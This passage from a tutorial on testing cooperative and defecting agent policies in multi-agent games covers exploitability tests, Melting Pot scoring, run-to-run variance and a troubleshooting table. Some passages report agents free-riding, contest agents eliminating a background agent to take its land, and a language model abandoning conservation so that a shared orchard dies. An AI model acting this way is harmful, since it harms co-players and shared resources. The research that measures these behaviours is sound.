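If five agents clean equally, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the other four do 10% each, it is 2.5. In the experiments with language models, this number fell over repeated trials for nearly every model. A fall by itself could mean efficient specialisation, but teams of GPT-6-Sol and several other models also cleaned less in total and earned less in later trials, which points to free-riding.

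A lazy agent from a high-reward population would be useless as a reference cooperator. Choosing which agent to freeze therefore requires testing the individual policy in the role it will play later.

In the running game, the most informative measure is the probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of the previous round. An unconditional cooperator should be very likely to cooperate after all four. Two cooperators playing each other will almost never produce the three outcomes that include a defection, so the tester has to force both players to defect in some rounds.

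### Train a fresh opponent

The trained defector is only one opponent and may not exploit other policies well. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest using their teacher experiment, in which a new selfish agent trains against a frozen policy, as a further measure of exploitability. This experiment tests whether a learner can find any way to cheat, including ways the trained defector never discovered.

In the running game, a fresh learner should reach 5 per round against the cooperator and 1 against the defector. Departures from these values are informative:

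- If the learner earns clearly more from the cooperator than the baseline defector does, the baseline defector is missing opportunities, and the measured temptation payoff is too low.
- If the learner settles at about 3 against the cooperator, the cooperator probably retaliates.
- If the learner earns more than 1 against the defector, it has found a way to make the defector cooperate.

The test can prove that a policy is exploitable but not that it is safe, because a learner may fail to exploit it only because the learner was poorly trained. Training several learners with different seeds reduces this risk. Some of the learners should start as copies of a competent agent when the policy is a defector that takes everything before a beginner can reach it.

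### Play with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, the test suite by Leibo and colleagues mentioned earlier, provides a standard procedure for testing agents with unfamiliar bots. The score is the average reward of the agents under test (the "focal population"), excluding the bots (the "background population"). *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the original two modes. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether the agents keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to fit in with them.

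The partner's reward, together with a direct measure of behaviour, identifies which baseline policy cooperates. The focal score alone is the wrong criterion. If an unfamiliar partner in the running game cooperates half the time, a cooperator earns 1 and the partner earns 4, while a defector earns 3 and the partner earns 0. Ranking by focal score would put the defector first, though both policies behave as intended.

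*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in the 2023 contest. Eight of 23 teams beat the best existing baseline on 51 held-out scenarios, and the winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each of the four games. But teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low rewards. In one game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory. The organisers concluded that future contests should also score the effect on the background population.

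Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest in *Beyond the high score*. They estimated each entry's abilities, such as reciprocity and following conventions, and its chance of success when a scenario required none of them. The top entries stood out mainly for this chance of success, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough because few scenarios required some of the abilities, but they support the view that a high score is weak evidence of cooperation.

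The contest's method of making bots is useful for baseline policies. The designers specified a behaviour, rewarded events that produced it, and trained the bots with some partners likely to resemble the agents under test. They then ran 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected any candidate that didn't behave as specified.

More recent results suggest that agents still struggle with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers the successor contest, which was for agents built on language models, and finds that few of them did well across different settings and partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that its method beat the alternatives it tested in a two-player version of Coop Mining. However, the paper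 treats that game as a cooperative task, so the result provides little evidence about how the method performs with partners that defect.

The most relevant current evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who put five different language models in one team. In the river-cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. Its return was far lower than in a team of its own copies, but the mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In the harvesting game, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in its notes that this was futile, and the orchard died as early as it did with the other models' teams.

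Each model had only three seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But Claude, which cooperated with copies of itself, stopped cooperating in the harvesting game when others defected. Its play with copies of itself would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing it as a reference cooperator, since a reference cooperator is most needed when others defect.

### Repeat the training

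Playing more games with the same frozen policies makes their measured payoffs more precise, but gives no information about whether another training run would produce similar policies. If returns vary between runs with standard deviation $a$ and between games with standard deviation $b$, the standard error from $m$ runs with $n$ games each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{m} + \frac{b^2}{mn}}$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. Lerer and Peysakhovich covered both sources of variation by repeating the training as well as the games.

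The number of runs needed depends on the game. At an orientation weight of 0.5, the *SocialJax* returns hardly varied in Coins. In Clean Up, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered the mean return by 470, but the standard deviations were 340 and 410. With five runs at each weight, that difference would be only about two standard errors.

Averages can hide failed runs, so it is better to report every run. Trivedi and colleagues checked their rankings with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of results. This is sensible for ranking entries when a few games have extreme scores, but it can hide failed runs when training baseline policies. Suppose nine of twelve cooperative runs in the running game end with a payoff of 3 and three end with 1. The ordinary mean is 2.5, but the interquartile mean is 3, as if every run had succeeded. It is also better to retest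 the chosen policy on new games, because luck probably raised the best run's score a little.

### What to do about suspicious results

Most of these failures have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest ones to check first.

| Suspicious result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained at weight 0 cooperate with everyone | The library sums the rewards, or the agents share a critic with a single output | Print the rewards that reach each learner, and give each agent its own value |
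| Defectors cooperate, but only with partners that retaliate | Varied training partners taught agents with memory to reciprocate | Train them with partners that don't respond to defection |
| The matrix looks like a Stag Hunt in a known prisoner's dilemma | The cooperator retaliates, or the defector can't exploit cooperators | Check behaviour after a defection, then retrain whichever policy is at fault |
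| A fresh learner exploits the cooperator far better than the baseline defector does | The defector rarely met cooperators in training | Continue its training against frozen cooperators and defectors |
| Two defectors earn about as much as two cooperators | Defection mainly transfers reward, or the cooperators are undertrained | Compare the mixed pairings, then train the cooperators for longer |
| Cooperators do well only with partners from their own run | Each run settled on its own roles or conventions | Mix partners from several runs during training |
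| The group's return is high, but the frozen agent does no cleaning | The agent is lazy or has specialised in eating | Select agents by individual behaviour, or try a lower orientation weight |
| Many apples remain and returns are low | The agents are too altruistic, or never learned to harvest | Give more weight to the agent's own reward, or train for longer |
| Some seeds cooperate and others defect | The gradient is noisy, or the weight is close to the switching point | Use larger batches, or raise the weight |
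| The defector's results change from one checkpoint to the next | The learners are cycling, or their critics lag behind | Test several checkpoints, and try a lower actor learning rate or extra critic updates |
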